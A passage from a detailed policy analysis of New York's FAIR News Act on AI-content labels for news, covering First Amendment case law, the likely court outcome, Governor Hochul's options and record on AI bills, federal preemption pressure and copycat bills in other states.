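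The Second Circuit thought the law would pass under *Zauderer* if networks only had to disclose whatever policy they had chosen, but would fail even intermediate scrutiny if they had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. It asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which reading was correct. On 23 June 2026 that court concluded that networks do not have to follow the state's definition, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). Mann and Polster (2026), in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law*, expect this to save the law. News searches up to early December found no final ruling from the Second Circuit.

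This suggests that New York could more easily defend a rule requiring news companies to publish their AI policies, even if their policy is never to tell readers when they use AI. The newspaper audit found that few small papers have a public AI policy. A policy page would describe the service as a whole, and the state would not be adding a sentence to individual news stories. The rule could still be challenged, since a newspaper's editorial practices may have stronger protection than a social network's terms of service.

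In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a California law more demanding than the FAIR News Act. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports would force companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in New York, although the Second Circuit, which covers New York, relied on this one. The ruling gives critics of the FAIR News Act only modest support, because whether AI wrote an article is a question of fact rather than opinion.

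#### Factual and uncontroversial

Rottman argues that the label is not neutral because singling out AI "forces" newsrooms "to take a position on this public controversy". This overstates the label's effect, because a publisher can print the label and add that AI makes its journalism better.

The Second Circuit rejected a similar complaint from restaurants, which said that calorie labels implied calories mattered more than other nutritional facts. The judges replied that a city could reasonably choose one fact for restaurants to disclose. A disclosed fact can also be uncontroversial even when people argue about the subject, as with the current minimum wage.

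Critics rely mainly on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against California's disclosure rules for anti-abortion pregnancy centers. Licensed centers had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about someone else's services and concerned one of the country's most divisive subjects. An AI label mainly describes the publisher's own content, and its subject is much less divisive than abortion.

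The other half of *NIFLA* is a bigger problem for New York. California required unlicensed centers to state that they were unlicensed, a plain fact about themselves. The Court blocked that requirement too, even assuming that *Zauderer* applied, because California had not shown that people were being misled and the notice might have to appear in as many as 13 languages. New York's label is shorter, and the newspaper audit gives the state better evidence than California had, but a judge would still want proof that unlabeled AI articles cause a real problem.

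New York has already won one case about a label that mentions algorithms. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 makes businesses tell customers when software has used their personal data to set a price. The required wording is "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," according to Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure*. The National Retail Federation (NRF), a trade association, sued, arguing that the sentence would mislead shoppers.

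Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. In extracts printed by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, he reasoned that the label was necessarily accurate because the law applied only when a business had set a price using a customer's data. New York could make the same argument about the FAIR News Act, which requires a label only when AI has substantially created something. The argument is weaker there because whether AI "substantially" created an article is much harder to determine than whether a business used a customer's data. A reporter who did most of the thinking might sincerely believe that the label was false.

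The retailers have appealed, and NRF (2026) argues in its brief that Rakoff should not have applied *Zauderer*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief on the state's side in February. News searches found no decision on the appeal. If the retailers won because *Zauderer* did not apply even to prices, New York would have almost no chance of using it to defend a labeling rule for news. A win for the state would help the FAIR News Act much less than such a loss would hurt it, because a price is about as commercial as speech can be.

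### Older disclosure rules for the press

Newspapers have no general exemption from the law. They pay taxes, follow labor and antitrust laws, and keep contracts like other businesses. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue two Minnesota newspapers that had printed his name after promising to keep it secret, because the state's law on promises applied to everyone.

The FAIR News Act regulates only "news media", so it is not a general law. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on large amounts of paper and ink, which fell almost entirely on a few newspapers. The justices worried that a government able to single out the press could use that power to punish it. A labeling rule for every business that publishes AI content would avoid this objection, but it would still compel speech.

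Supporters of the bill have a more direct precedent in *Lewis Publishing v. Morgan* (1913), in which the Supreme Court upheld a 1912 federal law. The law required newspapers and magazines that used a cheap postal rate to mark paid articles as advertisements. The decision shows that requiring a short label inside a newspaper is not automatically unconstitutional. The rule is still in federal law, and the American press has kept its independence under it for more than a century.

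Yet the Court upheld the postal law as a condition of subsidized postage and said it was not approving a general power to regulate newspapers. The FAIR News Act offers publishers no subsidy in return for the label. The postal law also deals with hidden advertising, which readers mistake for independent journalism, whereas an accurate weather report written by AI does not deceive anyone about whose interests it serves.

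Federal law has similarly required radio and television stations to identify their sponsors since the early days of broadcasting. The reasons for that rule are even narrower, because stations use the limited public airwaves under government licenses, and the Supreme Court has allowed more regulation of them than of newspapers. Websites and podcasts need no license. New York would have a somewhat better case if it limited its label to broadcasters, but the label would then miss most AI-written news.

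In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against applying a disclosure law to newspapers. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites, including those of newspapers, to publish who had paid for each political advertisement and how much. The Washington Post, the Baltimore Sun and other publishers sued, and the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing the law against them. It found that Maryland had compelled the newspapers to speak and had singled out political speech, and that the law would fail even a standard more lenient than strict scrutiny. The judges also noted that Russian operatives had relied mostly on social media and unpaid posts rather than paid advertisements on news sites.

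McManus is probably the critics' closest appellate precedent. Maryland required only facts about paid advertisements, which should have been easier to defend than a rule about news. The ruling is not binding in New York, though, and the Maryland law was more burdensome in some ways. A publisher that knows it used a chatbot can add a label in seconds, but Maryland's law made newspapers collect information from advertisers and keep records for state inspection. Some newspapers said they might stop running political advertisements to avoid the trouble.

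### Whether the state's reasons are good enough

Under strict scrutiny, a state must identify an actual problem and show that its limit on speech is necessary to solve it. The bill's sponsors and its findings give three main reasons for the rule: protecting public trust, preserving "human news work", and preventing harm to readers from false AI content.

The trust argument is weak because the available experiments suggest that labels leave trust unchanged or reduce it slightly. A judge might accept public trust as an important goal and still find that the label does not advance it. The state would also have to explain why it should be responsible for people's trust in the press, which exists partly to criticize the state.

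The aim of preserving human news work could harm the bill's defense. The label could protect jobs only by discouraging AI articles, so the state would be compelling speech to discourage other lawful speech. In a concurring opinion in the DoorDash case, Judge Michael Park called the city's data rule "economic favoritism" for restaurants. He argued that a vague wish to support an industry cannot justify compelling its competitors to speak. Only Park signed that opinion, and the Second Circuit majority did not decide the point. But the New York State Senate's text states this aim openly, so opponents would not need to look for a hidden motive.

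The best reason for the label is to inform readers about a real risk of error. The newspaper audit found false claims far more often in AI-generated articles than in human ones. New York can point to this measured difference in quality. Vermont had no such difference to cite for its label on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, which the Second Circuit rejected in *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996). Vermont had relied on consumers' wish to know, and federal regulators had found no important difference between milk from treated and untreated cows. The court held that curiosity alone does not justify compelling even an accurate statement.

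#### The poor fit between the problem and the rule

Even so, the bill covers a lot of content unrelated to that risk, including entertainment programs, which people don't generally rely on for facts, and AI-written reports that an editor has carefully checked.

The copyright exemption could excuse some of the articles most likely to mislead, such as an unchecked AI article with an original introduction. Courts treat such gaps as evidence that a law does not really serve its stated purpose. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children partly because the state did not restrict violent cartoons or books. New York could correctly reply that its exemption reduces how much speech the bill compels, but the exemption would be easier to defend if it depended on the risk of error instead of the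 presence of original wording.

New York would also have to explain why it had not chosen a milder rule. It could exempt AI text that an editor had reviewed, as the European Union does. It could also require only a published AI policy, pay for an optional certification scheme, or use existing laws against deception to pursue publishers that invent reporters. In the DoorDash case, the city lost under intermediate scrutiny because it had no evidence that milder options, such as asking customers whether they wanted to share their details, would have worked less well. The FAIR News Act's findings claim "ample evidence" of AI's faults but cite none and do not discuss alternatives.

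The label's small size also matters. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, John Mendez, a federal judge in California, considered a law against deceptive AI content about elections. Christopher Kohls had parodied a campaign advertisement, imitating Kamala Harris's voice. The law allowed parodies only with a label in text as large as the largest text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment.

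New York's label could be small as long as it was conspicuous, and the bill would not prohibit any content. A judge could therefore find the requirement much less burdensome than California's. But Judge Mendez also held that a compelled label on noncommercial speech dilutes the speaker's own message, and that reasoning applies to labels of any size. His rulings do not bind New York courts.

### Whether an injunction would be a prior restraint

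Courts are even more hostile to bans on speech before publication, called prior restraints, than to penalties afterward, because a ban can keep the public from ever seeing the material. Rottman told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that a court could use the bill's injunctions to halt publication of anything it considered noncompliant, and that this could lead to political censorship.

An injunction that followed the bill's wording would only require labels, and the publisher could still run any story it liked. That is quite different from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

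*Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the leading early case, shows why the critics' worry is still reasonable. A state court had ordered a Minneapolis newspaper not to publish any more "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" material. The publisher could still print other things, and the judge had ruled only after a hearing. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the publisher would have to guess which future articles a judge might find defamatory and could be punished for contempt if he guessed wrong.

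A requirement to label everything that AI "substantially" created could put an editor in a similar position, because the term is so unclear. An editor on deadline who is unsure whether a story needs a label might hold it back. Unlike the Minneapolis publisher, though, that editor could easily be safe by adding the label.

New York could also cite *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973). Pittsburgh had ordered a newspaper to stop listing job advertisements under separate headings for men and women. The Supreme Court decided that the order was not a prior restraint because it was clear, dealt with a practice the newspaper had followed repeatedly, and did not suppress any speech that might have been protected. The first two reasons could apply to a narrow order about, for example, a publisher's automated football reports. The third would not, because news has full protection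 and the advertisements were commercial and discriminatory.

A judge would therefore probably uphold a narrow injunction if the labeling rule itself were valid. An order that named a particular AI system and required a label on its unedited output would leave little doubt about what it required. The bill does not provide for orders to take down old articles or submit new ones for approval, which would be full prior restraints. Under the bill's severability clause, courts that strike down some parts are to keep the valid ones, so a judge could remove the injunctions and leave the civil penalties.

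### The likeliest ruling

If the bill became law, news organizations would probably sue in federal court before it took effect and ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement while a case continues. The Second Circuit has said that in free-speech cases, the main consideration in granting one is usually whether the challengers are likely to win. In *Volokh v. James*, the plaintiffs sued two days before the social media law was due to start, and a judge blocked the law about ten weeks later.

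A federal judge would probably block the rule, at least for ordinary news articles. A reasonable estimate of the chance is three in four. The judge would most likely rule that the label compels noncommercial speech from the press, that strict scrutiny applies, and that New York has not shown a close enough fit between the rule and the errors it is meant to address. The critics' argument about tailoring is stronger than their argument about neutrality, and a judge could accept that the label states a true and useful fact and still strike down the rule.

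A court could reach a different result, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on a compelled label for AI-made news and, as the Second Circuit has noted, has "never clearly specified" when *Zauderer* applies. A judge who saw the label as product information would probably uphold it, because the burden is small and the audit shows a real difference in accuracy. The federal courts could also ask New York's Court of Appeals for a narrower reading, as they did with the social media law. Limiting the rule to news that AI wrote without meaningful human involvement would reduce the problems with vagueness and entertainment, but the state would still be adding words to the news.

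How broadly a ruling would apply is also uncertain. After *Moody*, challengers who want a court to strike down a whole law must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its valid ones, which requires evidence about every kind of content the law covers. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court also limited federal judges' power to protect people who are not part of a lawsuit. If the state's newspaper association won an injunction, the Attorney General might still be able to enforce the rule against a small newsletter that is not a member.

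The outcome could depend on which case reaches the courts first. New York's chances would be best against a publisher that ran unedited weather bulletins from a language model, because the label would be plainly true and no reporter's judgment would be involved. They would be worst if the Attorney General had demanded a label on a newspaper's criticism of the state government.

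## What the governor can do with the bill

In early December 2026, Hochul had not yet decided what to do with the FAIR News Act, and her deadline was around the end of the year. She can sign the bill as it stands, sign it after lawmakers agree to change it, or veto it. She cannot rewrite it herself, and she cannot strike out single clauses, because New York's governor has that power only over spending.

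### The three outcomes

If Hochul signed the June text as written, it would take effect 60 days later. Publishers would have to decide for themselves what "substantially" means and whether archived articles need labels, and their trade associations would probably sue.

The governor's second option is to sign the bill after agreeing on a chapter amendment. New York calls each numbered law in a given year a "chapter." The governor's lawyers propose new wording, and the sponsors and legislative leaders accept or negotiate it. She then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill that amends it, usually early in the next session. Clark reports that Hochul negotiated chapter amendments for at least five of the 40 bills she signed in the November batch.

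The agreement is a political promise that no court would enforce, and the original wording applies until the second bill becomes law. That could be awkward because the original bill takes effect so quickly. If Hochul signed it on 31 December and the legislature had not passed the amendment by 1 March, publishers would have to follow rules that she and lawmakers had already agreed to replace.

After a veto, newsrooms would keep using AI under their own policies and union contracts. The bill passed in June with enough votes to override a veto, but according to the magazine City & State, the legislature last overrode a governor in 2006. Democrats control both chambers, and many who voted for the bill would hesitate to defy a governor of their own party. They would also have little time, because the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December. Fahy and Rozic would almost certainly have to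 introduce a new bill in January.

Lawmakers could write a new bill to answer Hochul's objections, but that doesn't always work. In November, she vetoed a bill on pollinator-friendly gardens for the second time. Its supporters had pointed out that she signed a similar bill about solar panels, but she replied that her earlier concerns still applied.

### What a chapter amendment could change

The table lists the clauses an amendment could most plausibly change. Some of the possible changes come from laws Hochul has already signed, and others from the bill's critics or from Europe.

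| Part of the bill | Text passed in June | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Include preserving "human news work" | Keep only the findings about informing readers |
| News media | Includes entertainment programming | Cover only news reports |
| Reach | Anything accessible in New York | Cover only publishers operating in the state |
| Threshold | "Substantially" has no definition | Define it for each item, and exclude editing and translation |
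| Exemption | Content eligible for copyright registration | Exempt text that an editor has checked and taken responsibility for |
| Responsibility | Names no one | Cover whoever made the content and knew, or should have known, about the AI |
| Enforcement | Injunctions, fixed penalties and subpoenas | Add a warning before penalties, a cap on them and limits on demands for drafts |
| Effective date | 60 days after it becomes law | Allow 180 days, as the advertising law did |

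The new effective date and the rule on responsibility would be the easiest to agree on. If Hochul signed on 31 December, a 180-day delay would move the start from 1 March to 29 June 2027, giving lawmakers time to pass the other changes. Making whoever created the content responsible for it would address the broadcasters' complaint about network and wire-service reports.

However, borrowing some provisions from the advertising law would weaken the bill. That law exempts audio. If the news bill did the same, it would not require a label on a traffic bulletin written by a language model and read by a synthetic voice, which is one of the clearest cases for a label.

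Deleting the finding about human news work would take nothing away from readers, because no duty in the bill depends on it. It would also remove the sentence that opponents would most like to quote in court, although they could still quote earlier prints of the bill. The unions might object, since that sentence is nearly all that remains of their original aims.

Replacing the copyright exemption with one for checked articles would be the most useful change, because it would reward the work that prevents errors. It would probably also be the hardest to negotiate, because broadcasters expect the current exemption to cover nearly everything they air and would have little reason to give it up.

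No amendment of this kind would satisfy opponents who believe the state should not require any label on news. To meet that objection, Hochul would have to replace the label with something else, such as a duty to publish an AI policy. She has amended a bill on that scale before, with the RAISE Act.

### Who is asking for what

The unions want Hochul to sign the bill. In the June announcement published by the Writers Guild of America East, the guild's president, Tom Fontana, said he hoped she would sign it "quickly". Rebecca Damon of SAG-AFTRA and Elle Toussi of the Freelancers Union also asked her to sign it. The state AFL-CIO and the Directors Guild praised the bill in the same announcement but did not explicitly ask her to sign it. None of them asked her to restore the job protections that the sponsors had deleted.

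NYPIRG, the public interest research group, also wants the governor to approve the bill. Its November list accurately describes the final text, including the copyright exemption, so the group knew it was endorsing that version rather than the longer one. Most of the other bills on the list would also require disclosure, such as warnings on gas stoves and repair scores on digital products.

In early June, the New York State Broadcasters Association, the New York News Publishers Association and other trade groups wrote to Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie, asking him to oppose the bill. Technology and civil-society organizations also warned lawmakers about it, according to the R Street Institute. After the bill passed, free-expression groups and industry associations asked Hochul to veto it, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative reported in July. FIRE published its objections on 16 June, and the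 Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press was planning its own letter to the governor.

The New York State Broadcasters Association has promised to keep opposing the bill until Hochul decides, and it says its coalition includes "nearly every news entity in New York". But it may be the opponent most open to compromise. It negotiated protections for stations in the advertising law, and several of its objections to the news bill concern liability, which an amendment could fix.

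Although the association opposes the FAIR News Act, it supports a separate AI disclosure bill that would require companies to identify themselves when their software collects material from news sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026). That bill also needed Hochul's approval when it passed in June. The two positions are compatible, because requiring companies to identify themselves to a website does not add words to a news story. But they also match the association's interests, since the burden of the separate bill would fall on technology companies, while that of the FAIR News Act would fall on the association's own members.

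### Hochul's record on similar bills

Three of Hochul's earlier decisions are the best guide to this one.

| Measure | Who has the duty | What they must disclose | Hochul's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performer law | Producers of advertisements | That an ad contains a computer-made performer | Signed, December 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Safety plans and safety incidents | Signed after large changes, December 2025 |
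| Accuracy-warning bill | Owners, operators and licensees of generative AI systems | That output may be inaccurate | Vetoed, November 2026 |
| FAIR News Act | News media | That AI substantially created the content | None found by early December 2026 |

#### The advertising law

Hochul signed the synthetic performer law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. PYMNTS's *NY Bill Would Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Material in News Stories* (2026) wrongly dates the signing to February 2026, and the Ethics and Journalism Initiative wrongly dates it to June, the month the law took effect.

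Of the three measures, the advertising law is the most similar to the FAIR News Act. The law and the bill both require a conspicuous statement that AI made something, and they carry the same penalties. Unions supporting the bill therefore cite the law as a good sign, and Damon said that the bill "builds on" it.

But the advertising law applies to commercial speech, which a state has much more freedom to regulate. It also lets advertisers choose the wording of the disclosure, as the New York State Broadcasters Association explains, and exempts ads for films, television programs and other expressive works. Hochul's signature shows that she accepts AI labels in principle, but it is weak evidence that she would accept one on news.

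#### The RAISE Act

The RAISE Act would have required developers of large AI models to write safety plans and report safety incidents. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it without changes, according to a Verge report reprinted by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. NetChoice, a trade association for such companies, asked her to veto it, arguing in part that it would compel speech.

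Hochul signed the RAISE Act after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of a California law. The agreement cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

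This shows how much a chapter amendment can change, and that a compelled-speech objection does not always lead Hochul to veto a bill. But the comparison is limited because RAISE makes a few very large companies report on their safety practices, while the FAIR News Act would make thousands of publishers, some of them tiny, add a sentence to their work.

#### The vetoed warning notice

The accuracy-warning bill was a response to a 2024 incident in which Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the bill's sponsors, Vanel and Gonzalez. Campbell reports that ChatGPT already shows the kind of notice the bill would have required, but Grok, the chatbot on X, has a warning only in its terms of service.

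Hochul wrote that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" by covering all generative AI systems regardless of context, and that it might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". Her main example was artistic or expressive content that isn't meant to be factual. A program that writes fairy tales, for instance, would have had to warn users that the tales might be inaccurate.

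Part of that objection applies to the FAIR News Act, because its definition of news media includes entertainment programming. Lawmakers could fix that by limiting the definition to news. The bill is otherwise narrower than the one she vetoed. It covers one industry instead of every AI system, applies only to content made mostly by AI, and exempts content that can be copyrighted. Its label also states how the content was made, without suggesting that it might be wrong.

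The constitutional problem is harder to fix. A warning notice on a chatbot's screen describes a commercial product, so the state could defend it more easily than a label on a news story. If Hochul doubted that notice was constitutional, she has more reason to doubt the news label.

The lobbying on the two bills also differed. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta fought the warning notice, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association lobbied Hochul about it. The news industry is leading the opposition to the FAIR News Act, while the entertainment unions support it. Hochul vetoed the warning bill even though the legislature passed it almost unanimously. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise with her next year, and a veto of the FAIR News Act might lead to similar talks.

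#### The likeliest decision

Hochul has been willing to regulate AI. In 2026 she signed a law limiting the chatbot features that companies can offer children (Lewis, 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). She later signed a five-year moratorium on the sale of toys with AI chatbots, and she plans to make AI regulation a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). But both laws protect children from products, and neither regulates what newspapers print.

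Hochul has also helped local journalism through a program, begun in 2024, that gives local news outlets $30 million a year in payroll tax credits. Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that he found this encouraging. But Hochul could also cite the program to justify a veto, by saying that the state already helps to preserve journalists' jobs without regulating what their employers publish.

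*Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills* (King, 2026) named the election as one of the political considerations in Hochul's decisions. Hochul has now won another term, so she has less need to please either the unions or the publishers.

Hochul seems slightly more likely to sign the bill with a chapter amendment (an estimated 45% chance) than to veto it (40%), and much less likely to sign it unchanged (15%). An amendment would let her give the unions a law while addressing the broadcasters' practical complaints, and she has handled AI bills that way before. The main reason for doubt is her November veto, in which she raised a constitutional objection to a milder rule.

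### Federal pressure on state AI laws

On the day Hochul signed the advertising law, President Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, required the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to identify the most burdensome laws, and states with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many state AI laws.

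An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only Congress or a court can do that, so the order's effect depends on lawsuits, funding and new legislation. It did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act the following week, and the advertising law took effect on schedule. Her two laws on children's chatbots are weaker evidence that she is defying the order, because it said the proposed legislation should not override child-safety laws.

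Most of the order is about burdens on companies that build AI, but one passage could apply to the FAIR News Act. In it, the order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make AI "developers or deployers" disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system, so a newspaper that publishes articles written by a chatbot could qualify.

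The bill would still be an odd priority for the federal government, because it would not require OpenAI or Google to change their models or report anything, and it would not limit how much AI a publisher could use. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, but for AI models, not news stories.

The New York State Broadcasters Association had "no doubt" that the Justice Department would review the advertising law, and the department might review this bill too. A federal lawsuit would probably add little to the bill's legal risk, because publishers already have a strong First Amendment case and good reason to sue. But the threat to broadband money, which publishers could not make, could give Hochul another reason to veto or narrow the bill.

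### Copies in other states

When the R Street Institute published its commentary on 1 October 2026, no other state had a statute on how newsrooms may use AI. Some states require similar disclosures in other fields. California and Illinois, for example, make employers disclose their use of AI in hiring.

Legislators in other states may copy New York's bill whatever Hochul decides. Calvert expects the constitutional questions to return even after a veto, because people expect the bill's language to be "introduced in other statehouses". State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, so a few bills on AI in newsrooms would be unsurprising.

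If several states passed their own versions of the bill, a national website would have to satisfy all of them, because people in any state can read almost any article online. One state might exempt articles checked by an editor, while another might exempt only those that could be copyrighted. The website could show different labels to readers in different states or follow the strictest rule for everyone. The R Street Institute warns that such a patchwork would harm news outlets wherever they operate.

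Critics cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative also worry about how officials in states more hostile to the press would use the same powers. A chapter amendment in New York would not necessarily prevent this, because another state could copy the text that passed in June instead of the amended law.
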